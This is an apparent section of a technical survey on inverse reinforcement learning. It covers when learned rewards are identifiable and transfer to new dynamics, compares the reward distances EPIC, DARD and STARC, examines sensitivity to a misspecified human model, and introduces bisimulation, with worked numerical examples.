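The two experts can share one environment if one is more patient than the other, meaning that their discount factors differ. The condition then becomes that the differences between the actions' transition tables, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1. It fails if all actions have the same effects, because the experts' choices then can't reveal a preference between futures. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition lets a single expert reveal the reward up to a constant, if the learner already knows that the reward depends only on the state. More generally, the learner can assume that the reward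 is a weighted sum of a few known features. It then needs less evidence because it has fewer weights to determine, but the result depends on the assumption being correct.

A learner cannot infer some preferences, however many experts it watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for preferences about an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose next value depends only on its current value and never on the agent's actions. A shopkeeper may love or hate rain, but this adds the same amount to the return of every ordering policy, so it never affects what the shopkeeper orders. The learner therefore cannot achieve function identity. This is harmless for an agent that manages the shop's stock, as long as the agent cannot influence the weather.

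A constraint can also hide how strongly an expert prefers an action. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, worth 0 and 2. Without constraints, an entropy-regularised expert with λ = 1 would take the better action 88 per cent of the time. A safety rule caps this at 75 per cent, so the expert takes it exactly 75 per cent of the time, and would do the same if the action were worth 20. A learner that doesn't know about the rule infers that the better action is worth only 1.1 more than the other. That reward reproduces the expert's behaviour under the rule, but it still predicts 75 per cent, rather than 88, once the rule is lifted. Even a learner that knows about the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1.

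### Where the two standards meet

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved when a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer exactly, meaning that it produces the right behaviour for every small change in the transition probabilities and every setting of the safety limits. They assume state-action rewards and an expert with entropy regularisation or a similar bonus that keeps every action in use. The data guarantee exact transfer if and only if they determine the reward up to an added constant. If the reward is unrestricted and the world has more than one state, data from a single environment are never enough.

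Adding a constant to a reward never changes behaviour. The proof of the converse uses the fact that two rewards lead to the same behaviour in an environment only if they differ by one of its averaged shaping bonuses. The form of these bonuses depends on the transition probabilities, so it changes whenever they do. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every permitted environment, their difference must be a shaping bonus for all of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, however small the permitted changes, there are two permitted environments whose only shared shaping bonuses are constants, so the rewards can differ only by a constant.

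The result shows that behavioural equivalence becomes the same standard as function identity if behaviour must be equal across a set of dynamics in which every transition probability can vary a little independently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later call such a set full-dimensional. A reward that must work under any such change has to meet the standard of function identity, but a weaker standard is often enough when we know exactly which environments matter. For instance, a reward learned from two experts works in a third environment if every shaping bonus that the first two environments do not rule out is also a shaping bonus in the third.

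The equivalence depends on its assumptions. If rewards may depend on the next state, ordinary potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged under all dynamics, so exact transfer does not require recovering the reward up to a constant. The equivalence also does not allow the reward to be rescaled. The entropy bonus fixes the scale, so doubling every reward makes the expert less random.

The entropy bonus also makes the theorem strict. Suppose the learned reward in the robot's hall is 5.9 for room B instead of 6. An ordinary optimal agent goes to room A under both rewards, and it still does if the doors stick slightly more or less. An entropy-regularised agent tries door B slightly less often than it would under the true reward. Under the theorem, this is a failure of transfer, even though the agent loses almost no reward. The theorem covers only exact agreement, whereas a learner with limited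 data needs to know how large the errors can be.

### Two environments that are nearly alike

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner can satisfy the rank condition and still learn a reward with the wrong sign. Their example has two states, here called low and high, and two buttons, left and right. The true reward is 1 for each step in the high state and 0 in the low state, but the learned reward is −1 in the high state. The discount factor is 0.9 and λ is 1.

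The learner watches two experts. In the first environment, the buttons do nothing, and the next state is low with probability 0.75. In the second, the next state is low with probability 0.25, except that pressing left in the low state raises this probability slightly, say to 0.26. Solving the model for a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay low, gives the following behaviour.

| Environment | When the next state is low | Presses left in the low state, true reward | Presses left in the low state, reversed reward |
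|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 75% of the time, whatever the agent does | 50% | 50% |
| Second expert | 25% of the time, or 26% after pressing left in the low state | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| New environment | Only after pressing left in the low state | 21% | 96% |

The reversed reward fits the first expert's behaviour perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. A learner that knew both policies exactly could tell 49.8 from 50.2 per cent and would reject the reversed reward. If it had only samples, it would need to see about 50,000 choices in the low state before the gap between the two predictions reached two standard errors.

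In the new environment, an agent that has the reversed reward and starts in the low state stays there for about 24 steps on average, by which time discounting has made later rewards worth little. Its discounted total under the true reward, including the entropy bonuses, is 5.9 out of a possible 15.5. An agent that starts in the high state loses nothing because it cannot leave. With both starting states equally likely, the average loss is about 4.81, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. Their printed formula for the new environment puts the choice in the high state instead of the low one. This must be a slip, since the loss would then be only about 1.14.

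The degree of difference between the two training environments therefore matters, and a yes-or-no rank condition cannot express it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure it with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. In the example, a reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of state and button. Ignoring an added constant leaves three dimensions. The rewards that explain one expert form a line in this space, and the two experts' lines cross at the true reward. With limited data, each line widens into a tube. If the lines are nearly parallel, the tubes overlap over a long distance, and the reversed reward lies inside the overlap. The angle is only 0.37 degrees when pressing left raises the probability of the low state by one percentage point, compared with 36 degrees when pressing left makes the low state certain.

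With more states, each expert leaves a higher-dimensional space of shaping bonuses. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on. The first is always zero because both spaces contain the constants, so the second angle, θ₂, shows how well the two environments separate rewards. Suppose each expert falls short of the optimum by at most e when judged by the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the loss in any new environment with the same states and actions is then at most

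e / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the entropy bonus and the environments. In the two-button example, the factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is about 98,000 for the small angle and 11 for the large one.

The bound is more useful for identifying what helps than for predicting the loss. With the usual entropy bonus, it contains a factor that grows exponentially as the discount factor approaches 1. For rewards of size up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and λ = 1, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe a worst case.

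Their experiment supports the general pattern. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and the learner received between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the learned reward was closer to the true one and the loss was lower in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions rearranged.

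A reward learned from a single expert can still transfer approximately if the new dynamics are close to the old ones. The guarantee improves as the largest principal angle between the old and new environments gets smaller. This fits the example of the lift, where a small repair could do only limited harm once the rewards had a maximum size. Training environments should therefore differ from each other when there are several, but a learner with only one should choose one that resembles the environment where the reward will be used.

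### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Demonstrations take skilled people's time, while changing the environment may be easy. A robotics laboratory can alter the weight of an object or the friction of a surface in minutes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose which environment from a fixed list the expert should perform in next.

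Their method tracks which aspects of the reward the demonstrations have determined. An environment is informative about an aspect if changing that aspect would noticeably change the expert's behaviour there. The learner first cycles through all the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests a demonstration wherever behaviour depends most on aspects that are still uncertain, which is also where a wrong reward could do the most damage.

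Villin and colleagues proved that, after this warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward can be learned from the environments, but not on how many environments there are. Their bound for simply taking turns grows with the number of environments, because the learner keeps returning to ones where it can learn nothing new. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows λ.

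In one test, the list contained 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A version that chose actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The version with a warm-up, which the proof covers, caught up with the first version after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In such a maze the expert wanders at random, which shows that all reachable squares are worth the same.

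Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 environments that were not on the training list. The rewards were learned from 100 demonstrations in randomly generated worlds with 20 states. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the evenly varied lists, every pair of training environments differed substantially, while in the unevenly varied lists some pairs were much more alike than others.

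| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows weaken the usual argument that a learned reward transfers better than a copied policy. In new environments, the learned reward did worse than copying the expert when the demonstrations came from a single environment, and better only when they came from several. The method of choosing those environments mattered little when the available ones all differed substantially, but much more when some were nearly redundant.

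For environments outside the list, the proof adds a second term to the loss. This term represents aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the listed ones. Only a different list can reduce it; more demonstrations or a better choice among the listed environments will not.

### Transfer to one known environment

We often know where a learned reward will be used. For example, a company may record drivers on a test track to train a car for city streets. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using expert demonstrations from a source environment and records of the outcomes of actions in a target environment.

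The obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the source, treat it as correct, and then solve the control problem in the target. Hao and colleagues call this modular. Any error left in the source equations passes directly into the target reward. Their coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, so the target's requirements influence the source estimate. They proved that this cancels the first-order effect of the leftover source error, leaving only smaller, higher-order effects. In the modular estimate, the effect is roughly proportional to the error. Both methods still have other errors, including those from limited target data. A test in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

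With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer, so coupling does not help choose between rewards that fit the source data equally well. Hao and colleagues make that choice by convention, fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy so that only one reward explains the expert. If the convention does not match the expert's real preferences, both methods can converge on the wrong behaviour in the target. The guarantees also require coverage, meaning that the states and actions that occur under good behaviour in the target must appear often enough in the source data.

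### Predicting responses to a new policy

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, a prediction they call a counterfactual. Rolland and colleagues compare inverse reinforcement learning with the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. They argue that a record of past behaviour is not enough for policy analysis. For example, predicting the effect of a Tobin tax, a small tax on financial transactions, requires knowing investors' preferences for trading.

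How much the economist needs to know about those preferences depends on the policy. Suppose a tax subtracts a known amount from the reward for each trade and doesn't change the dynamics. The rewards that explain the investors' past behaviour differ only by shaping bonuses, and subtracting the same tax from each preserves those differences, so they all predict the same response. Behavioural equivalence is therefore sufficient, provided the economist knows what a unit of money is worth on the reward scale. If a reform changes the dynamics, for example by making a position harder to sell later, some of these rewards can predict different responses from others.

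Economic models usually select one reward by a normalisation, for instance by setting the payoff of one option to zero in every state. Hao and colleagues trace such rules to Rust (1987) and to Hotz and Miller (1993), and treat their own convention as a general version of them. A normalised reward can give wrong predictions in a new environment. In the two-button example, setting the payoff of the left button to zero in both states and fitting the first expert gives a reward of zero everywhere. This reward explains that expert perfectly, as do the true reward and the reversed one. In the new environment, however, it predicts that people in the low state will press left 50 per cent of the time, whereas the true reward predicts 21 per cent and the reversed one 96 per cent.

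### States that no training environment contains

The guarantees of transfer to new dynamics all assume that the old and new environments share the same states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds also require that the agent visit every state with some minimum frequency, whatever its policy. Villin and colleagues drop that requirement, but demonstrations then cannot reduce the part of the error that comes from the rewards of states the expert cannot reach in any listed environment. Skalse and colleagues likewise found that even the full distribution of a Boltzmann-rational expert's trajectories gives no information about the rewards of unreachable transitions.

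If builders add a room D to the robot's hall, observing a second or third building without such a room does not show the learner D's reward. The learner can estimate that reward only by assuming that it depends on features D shares with the other rooms. If people prefer warm rooms to cold ones in buildings whose rooms differ in both warmth and size, the learner can estimate a weight for each feature and use both weights to estimate D's reward. But if D is the only room with a staircase, the data contain no evidence about staircases, and their weight can take any value that the learner's prior assumptions allow.

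## Distances between reward functions and what they guarantee

The proofs about fixed and changing environments treat a learned reward as either right or wrong. In practice a learned reward is almost never exactly right, so researchers also need to know how wrong it is and how much the error could reduce return.

The obvious measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two rewards over all transitions. Skalse and colleagues point out that it is an unreliable guide to whether two rewards rank policies alike. For any reward R and positive number c, R and cR rank all policies alike, yet the distance between them grows without limit as c grows. If ε is a tiny positive number, εR and −εR are almost the same numbers, yet they rank the policies in opposite orders. Shaping can also change the numbers greatly without changing behaviour.

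A useful distance between reward functions has to remove harmless differences before it compares the numbers. The three main distances of this kind, EPIC, DARD and STARC, differ in what they count as harmless. All three are pseudometrics, meaning that the distance is the same in both directions, going through a third reward is never shorter than going directly, and two different rewards can be at distance zero.

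### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to ignore potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number, the changes that are safe whatever the dynamics. EPIC first replaces each reward with a canonical form, a standard version shared by all rewards that differ only by shaping. The user chooses a probability distribution over states and another over actions. If S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from these distributions, the canonical form is

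C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The formula takes the reward for a transition, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts both a constant and the average reward for leaving s. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so the transition's own reward and the average subtracted from it fall by the same amount, and these changes cancel. Shaping also adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for arriving in s′, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′). The formula adds γ times that average, so these changes cancel too. Subtracting the constant cancels the remaining shaping terms.

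The table shows the result for the three-state chain when the states are weighted equally and leaving the goal has a reward of 0 before shaping.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 4.5 | −0.23 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | −4 | 0.47 |
| Waiting in the middle | 0 | −0.5 | −0.23 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −5 | −0.23 |

An error in the learned reward for one transition enters these averages and so affects other transitions. Gleave and colleagues show that the effect is proportional to the probability of that transition under the chosen distributions, which is a reason to spread probability widely. With three equally likely states and three equally likely actions, an error of 1 changes the correction to any transition by at most 0.14.

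EPIC then compares the two canonical forms over a coverage distribution, the set of transitions, with weights, that the user wants the comparison to cover. It computes their Pearson correlation ρ and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the canonical forms are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling a reward does not change the distance. Path and Cliff, the two grid rewards that lead to the same behaviour only if the agent never slips, have an EPIC distance of 0.27. Transitions without weight do not affect the distance, so if the user's distributions leave out room C of the robot's hall, a mistake about C has no effect on it.

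Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret. An agent that follows an optimal policy for the learned reward loses at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

of the true return. The size of the true reward, ‖R‖, has to appear because doubling every reward doubles the regret but leaves D unchanged. The factor 1/(1 − γ) reflects the time over which errors accumulate, about 10 steps if γ is 0.9. K measures how well the coverage distribution fits the agent's behaviour. At any given time, neither the optimal policy for the true reward nor the one for the learned reward may make a transition with more than K times its probability in the coverage distribution. If one of these policies uses a transition that the coverage distribution omits, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears. Equal weights on all transitions always work, with K no larger than the number of states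 squared times the number of actions, and the bound then holds under any dynamics.

This generality makes the bound very loose. The chain has three states and three actions (forward, back and wait), so K is 27 and the factor 16K/(1 − γ) is 4,320. The best possible return is 0.9, so the bound is uninformative until the distance falls below a thousandth. Weights closer to the two optimal policies' behaviour would tighten it, but finding those policies requires the training that EPIC is meant to avoid.

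EPIC also needs a true reward for comparison. If evaluating the true reward takes a lot of resources, the developers of a benchmark can evaluate it once, build a proxy within a known distance of it, and compare learned rewards with the proxy. A learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the proxy plus the proxy's distance from the true reward. If there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models learned by different methods and placing more trust in the larger groups. That would not expose a mistake that all the methods share, such as a wrong assumption about how people choose.

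"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" defines two simpler distances to compare with EPIC. Episode return correlation (ERC) applies the Pearson formula to the returns of whole episodes, but if episodes can start in different states, shaping can give it almost any value. Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) is based on the smallest distance between one reward and any reward equivalent to the other. It ignores shaping and scale, but its value can depend on which reward comes first, and in large environments it can only be approximated.

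### DARD

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, its averages include jumps that no agent can make, such as going from the start of the chain straight to the goal. These jumps do no harm if a person wrote the reward function, but a learned reward function was not trained on them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network's reward for this is likely to be arbitrary, and EPIC includes it in the comparison.

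Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose the transitions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

In DARD, S′ is a state that action A could lead to from s, and S″ is one that an action could lead to from s′. Shaping still cancels, and DARD uses the same Pearson formula as EPIC. The last term can still contain an impossible transition, since S″ follows from s′ and not from S′, but s′ and S′ are usually close together.

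DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same when the learned reward is used. Wulfe and colleagues concede that someone who knows nothing about the dynamics could reasonably count two rewards as different even if they differ only on impossible transitions. They also found that DARD works badly when neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward. This happens with a robot that acts in very short time steps and has a smoothly changing reward, such as its distance from a target. Subtracting the local average then leaves mostly the noise in the learned reward.

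Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues also note that DARD does not fully remove the influence of impossible transitions. In their counterexample, the agent moves round a cycle of three states regardless of its actions, and every possible transition has a reward of 0. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance, even though all policies are equally good under both. It is also unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies as the original did, because its last term depends jointly on s and s′ in a way that no potential can.

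### STARC

STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues defined for a single environment with specified dynamics. In such an environment, S′-redistribution does not change how a reward function ranks policies, so STARC ignores differences due to S′-redistribution, shaping and scale.

The calculation begins by canonicalising each reward, using a linear formula that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ by shaping and S′-redistribution. The simplest such formula is value-adjusted levelling. It uses a fixed policy π, which can be any policy, for instance one that acts at random:

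c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where V^π(s) is the expected return from s under π. Averaging over the next state removes S′-redistribution, while V^π acts as a potential and removes shaping. What remains is the advantage of the action over the policy, or how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the outset.

In the chain, let π be the policy of always waiting. Waiting earns nothing under the original reward, so the formula leaves that reward unchanged. Under the shaped reward, waiting in the middle has a return of −5. The formula then recovers the original rewards, giving −4 + 5 = 1 for the step from the middle to the goal and 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 for the step from the start to the middle.

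The next step is to normalise the canonical reward by dividing it by its size, so that scale no longer matters. A reward that is zero everywhere stays as it is. The final step is to measure the distance between the two normalised rewards. The user can choose how to define size and distance. With Euclidean distance and a factor of one half, the result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

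Skalse and colleagues explain the construction geometrically. A reward is an arrow with one coordinate for each transition. A policy is a point whose coordinates give how often it makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. Multiplying each coordinate of the reward by the matching coordinate of the policy and adding the products gives the policy's expected return. The policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward affects their ranking only through the part of its arrow parallel to this solid. With three states and three actions, a reward has 27 coordinates, but only 6 dimensions remain after canonicalisation. Up to constant factors, a STARC distance is the angle between two rewards' arrows after canonicalisation.

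### Soundness and completeness

A distance is sound if a small value guarantees low regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward R₁ and J₂(π) its expected return under the learned reward R₂. Soundness requires a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the true return lost by switching from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the difference in true return between the best and worst policies, so the bound limits the loss as a fraction of that difference. Soundness covers every switch that does not lower return under the learned reward, including those made by an agent whose training stops early, whereas Gleave and colleagues' bound for EPIC covers only optimal policies.

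The central step in the proof that STARC distances are sound applies when the normalised learned and true rewards give every policy returns that differ by at most u. If a change of policy does not lower the return under the learned reward, it can lower the return under the true one by at most 2u, because the learned reward can overstate the new policy's return by at most u and understate the old policy's by at most u.

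A distance is complete if a large value guarantees that relying on the learned reward can do harm. Formally, there must be a constant L > 0 such that, for every true reward R₁ and learned reward R₂, some change of policy does not lower expected return under R₂ but lowers it under R₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). Soundness rules out false positives, where a harmful reward gets a small distance, and completeness rules out false negatives, where a harmless reward gets a large one. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

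All sound and complete distances are therefore equivalent up to constants. Let w be the largest share of the available return that an approved switch can lose. If d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, then L₁d₁ ≤ w because d₁ is complete, and w ≤ U₂d₂ because d₂ is sound. So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument with d₁ and d₂ swapped shows that d₂ is at most a constant times d₁. Skalse and colleagues regard this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the difference between rewards.

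That claim is too strong for practical purposes because the constants depend on the environment and the theorem does not require them to be close to 1. Two such distances can therefore differ on which of two learned rewards is closer to the true reward. In Skalse and colleagues' experiments, the choice of norm changed how well the distance predicted regret.

### A regret bound without soundness

EPIC is neither sound nor complete, despite its regret bound. In the earlier example of the lift that is equally likely to stop at the first or the second floor, suppose the true reward is 101 for the first floor and −99 for the second, while the learned reward is 99 and −101. Staying put has a reward of 0. A ride is worth 1 on average under the true reward and −1 under the learned one, so the robot should ride whenever it can, but it never does and gains none of the available reward. Yet the two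 reward functions are so similar that the EPIC distance between them, with equal weight on all transitions, is only 0.008.

The regret bound still holds because it multiplies the distance by the size of the true reward, which is huge compared with the 1 per ride at stake. Adding even larger amounts that cancel on average would bring the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero, and the robot would still lose all the return at stake. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with the return available. If only 1 was available, losing 1 is a complete failure, however large the rewards for individual transitions are.

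The small EPIC distance is partly justified, though. If the lift stops at the first floor with probability p, a ride is worth 200p − 99 under the true reward and 200p − 101 under the learned one. These values have opposite signs only if p lies between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent, so the two rewards would lead to the same behaviour with nearly any other lift.

### What a distance of zero means

If the coverage distribution includes every conceivable transition, an EPIC distance of zero means that two reward functions differ only by shaping and positive scaling, so they rank all policies the same way under any dynamics. A STARC distance of zero guarantees only that they rank all policies the same way under the stated dynamics.

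EPIC's condition is slightly stricter than agreement under all dynamics. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, the agent can earn reward only by taking one action in one state, such as pressing a button. Pressing it either leaves the agent where it is or moves it to a second state. One reward function gives 1 for staying and 0.1 for moving, and the other gives 0.1 for staying and 1 for moving. Whatever the probability of moving, both rank policies by how often they press the button, with early presses counting for more. Yet their EPIC distance is 0.70, almost that of two unrelated rewards.

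The next table lists both distances for this pair and for others from earlier examples. The EPIC distances give equal weight to every conceivable transition. The STARC distances use value-adjusted levelling, Euclidean distance and a reference policy of doing nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Rewards compared | Dynamics | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: original and shaped | Every step succeeds | 0 | 0 |
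| Hall: 10, 6, 1 and 10, 1, 6 for rooms A, B, C | Door A opens | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| The same | Door A locked | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Lift: 101, −99 and 99, −101 | Either floor, with equal chance | 0.008 | 1 |
| The same | Always the second floor | 0.008 | 0 |
| Button: 1, 0.1 and 0.1, 1 | Either outcome, with any chance | 0.70 | 0 |

The STARC distance for the hall is well above zero even when door A is unlocked, because the two rewards rank B and C differently. Locking door A nearly doubles the distance because it removes the one room they agreed on.

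Gleave and colleagues deliberately left the dynamics out of their distance because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in use. They also point out that no distance can give a lower limit on regret in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return, so even the worst reward causes no regret. A distance can therefore be complete only for a stated environment.

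Skalse and colleagues reply that an evaluator can use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will work. Value-adjusted levelling requires only samples of transitions from that environment, not a formula for its dynamics. This is convincing if such samples are available, for example from a good simulator, but it doesn't help someone who can't say what will change. An evaluator who can at least list the likely environments could calculate a STARC distance for each and look at the largest. Wulfe and colleagues' distance suits learned rewards in physical settings with stable dynamics, where EPIC's use of impossible transitions distorts its results most, but it lacks the guarantees of the other two.

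### Small errors in the model of the human

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm has to assume a behavioural model, a rule for how a person's reward produces their actions. No such rule describes real people exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a STARC distance to measure how much harm a small error in the rule can do.

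Skalse and Abate's general result concerns Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised models. The learned reward is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the person's true reward if and only if the person always behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. This condition is hard to apply, so they also examined particular kinds of error.

One is a small error in the action probabilities, which also arises when the learner estimates them from a limited sample. For any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, no such error is small enough to guarantee a distance below 1, the maximum. The reason is again that εR and −εR are opposite rewards but produce almost the same behaviour when ε is small. Suppose that a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 faces a single choice between acting and doing nothing. If acting is worth 0.01, the person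 acts 50.25 per cent of the time, and if it is worth −0.01, 49.75 per cent. Excluding very small rewards does not solve the problem, because a large reward whose parts mostly cancel can also make the available actions almost equal in value.

A wrong discount factor has a similar effect. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at another state on the way. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.91 and the algorithm assumes 0.90. Adding 90 to the reward for the first leg of the detour and subtracting 100 from the second leaves the detour's value unchanged at a factor of 0.90, since 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the altered reward from the original. At a factor of 0.91, the same changes make the detour worth 1 less. If the detour was really better by half a point, the altered reward makes it look worse by half a point.

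Skalse and Abate proved that, in any environment where actions make a difference, even the smallest error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee that the distance between the learned and true rewards is below 0.5. The same is true of any error in the assumed dynamics, because rewards that differ by S′-redistribution under one set of dynamics can rank policies quite differently under another, as in the lift example.

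Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as typical of unrelated rewards. But by their formula, unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 is the distance between any reward that ranks policies and one that gives every policy the same value. Either way, a learning method whose best guarantee is a distance of 0.5 guarantees very little.

Some errors do no harm. For example, if the algorithm's estimate of the demonstrator's reliability is wrong, the learned reward has the wrong scale but still ranks policies correctly.

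These are all worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the algorithm would never choose that pair. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards, for example to simple ones, might restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward is still among them. The discount example needed changes of 90 and 100 to move a value by 1. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would not normally make such changes, but the theorems show that this protection comes from the preference rather than from the data.

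Skalse and Abate's longer article cites two studies on whether learning the behavioural model from data could remedy this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner cannot reliably recover a person's reward and decision rule together from one set of behaviour just by preferring the simplest combination. A more encouraging 2021 study by Chan and colleagues confirmed that wrong models can cause large errors in the reward, but found that better models reduced them.

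### From the best action to the whole reward

People who are still learning what they want also break the usual assumptions. A new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before settling on thrillers, so the early choices are weak evidence of the subscriber's tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) analyses a predictor that revises its estimate of the reward after each action it observes such a learner take.

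Measures of a reward predictor's accuracy range from weak to strong. The weakest, best-response distance, is the true return lost by acting on the predicted reward, so it only requires the predictor to identify the best action. A stronger one uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, to compare how often a Boltzmann-rational agent would take each action under the predicted and true rewards. The strongest compares the two reward functions value by value. These measures correspond roughly to having the same optimal policies, the same noisy behaviour and the same function.

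How strong a standard the predictor can meet depends on the learner. Suppose we know only that the learner is no-regret, meaning that its average loss per step tends to zero. The predictor can then meet the weakest standard by assuming that the learner's last action is the best one. If there is a single state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

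The stronger standards cannot be met, because a learner that takes the same action from the beginning may strongly prefer it or be indifferent among all the actions. No prediction can be close to both possibilities, and the error recurs at every step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that such a learner can reveal only its favourite action.

A learner that settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals much more, because the predictor can recover the rewards from how often each action occurs, up to a constant fixed by convention. If the learner's total error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, the predictor's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

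Abdel Sadek and colleagues list the two weaker measures as open problems for this learner and conjecture how fast the errors grow. In the single-state case, only the rate can be open, because if every estimated reward is within u of the true one, choosing the wrong action loses at most 2u of reward, by the same argument as in the proof of soundness.

They consider the weakest measure insufficient for many purposes, since one may want a reward that still produces good behaviour in a different environment. Their strongest measure does not guarantee this either when there are several states. In that case, the predictor estimates Q, the long-run value of each action, and fixes the sum of the Q-values in each state by convention. One number per state remains undetermined, and this same freedom prevents a reward learned from one expert from transferring reliably to new dynamics.

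## Bisimulation: comparing states and environments by their rewards and consequences

EPIC, DARD and STARC compare two rewards defined on the same states and actions. But a learned system may divide up the world differently from its designers. For example, a robot that works from camera images has many images of a hall but no single state called "hall". Bisimulation can compare these different descriptions because it matches states by the rewards they give and the states they lead to, regardless of their names.

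### From computer processes to decision problems

Bisimulation comes from concurrency theory, the branch of computer science that studies processes running side by side. Around 1980, Robin Milner and David Park treated two processes as equivalent if each can match every move of the other and the resulting processes are again equivalent. Larsen and Skou extended this to processes with random moves in 1991. In 2003, Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes to shrink problems that were too large to solve. They merged equivalent states to get a smaller problem whose solution would carry over to the original.

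A bisimulation relation sorts states into groups. Two states may share a group only if, for every action, they give the same expected reward and have the same total probability of leading into each group. Several groupings can satisfy this rule, and two states are bisimilar if they share a group in the coarsest one. To find it, an algorithm starts with all the states in one group and repeatedly splits any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their probabilities of reaching the current groups, until no more splits are needed.

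*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives the example of a grid with an exact copy of itself stacked on top. Each move has an even chance of taking the agent to the other level. The copy doubles the number of states, but each square is bisimilar to its copy, so merging each pair recovers the original grid.

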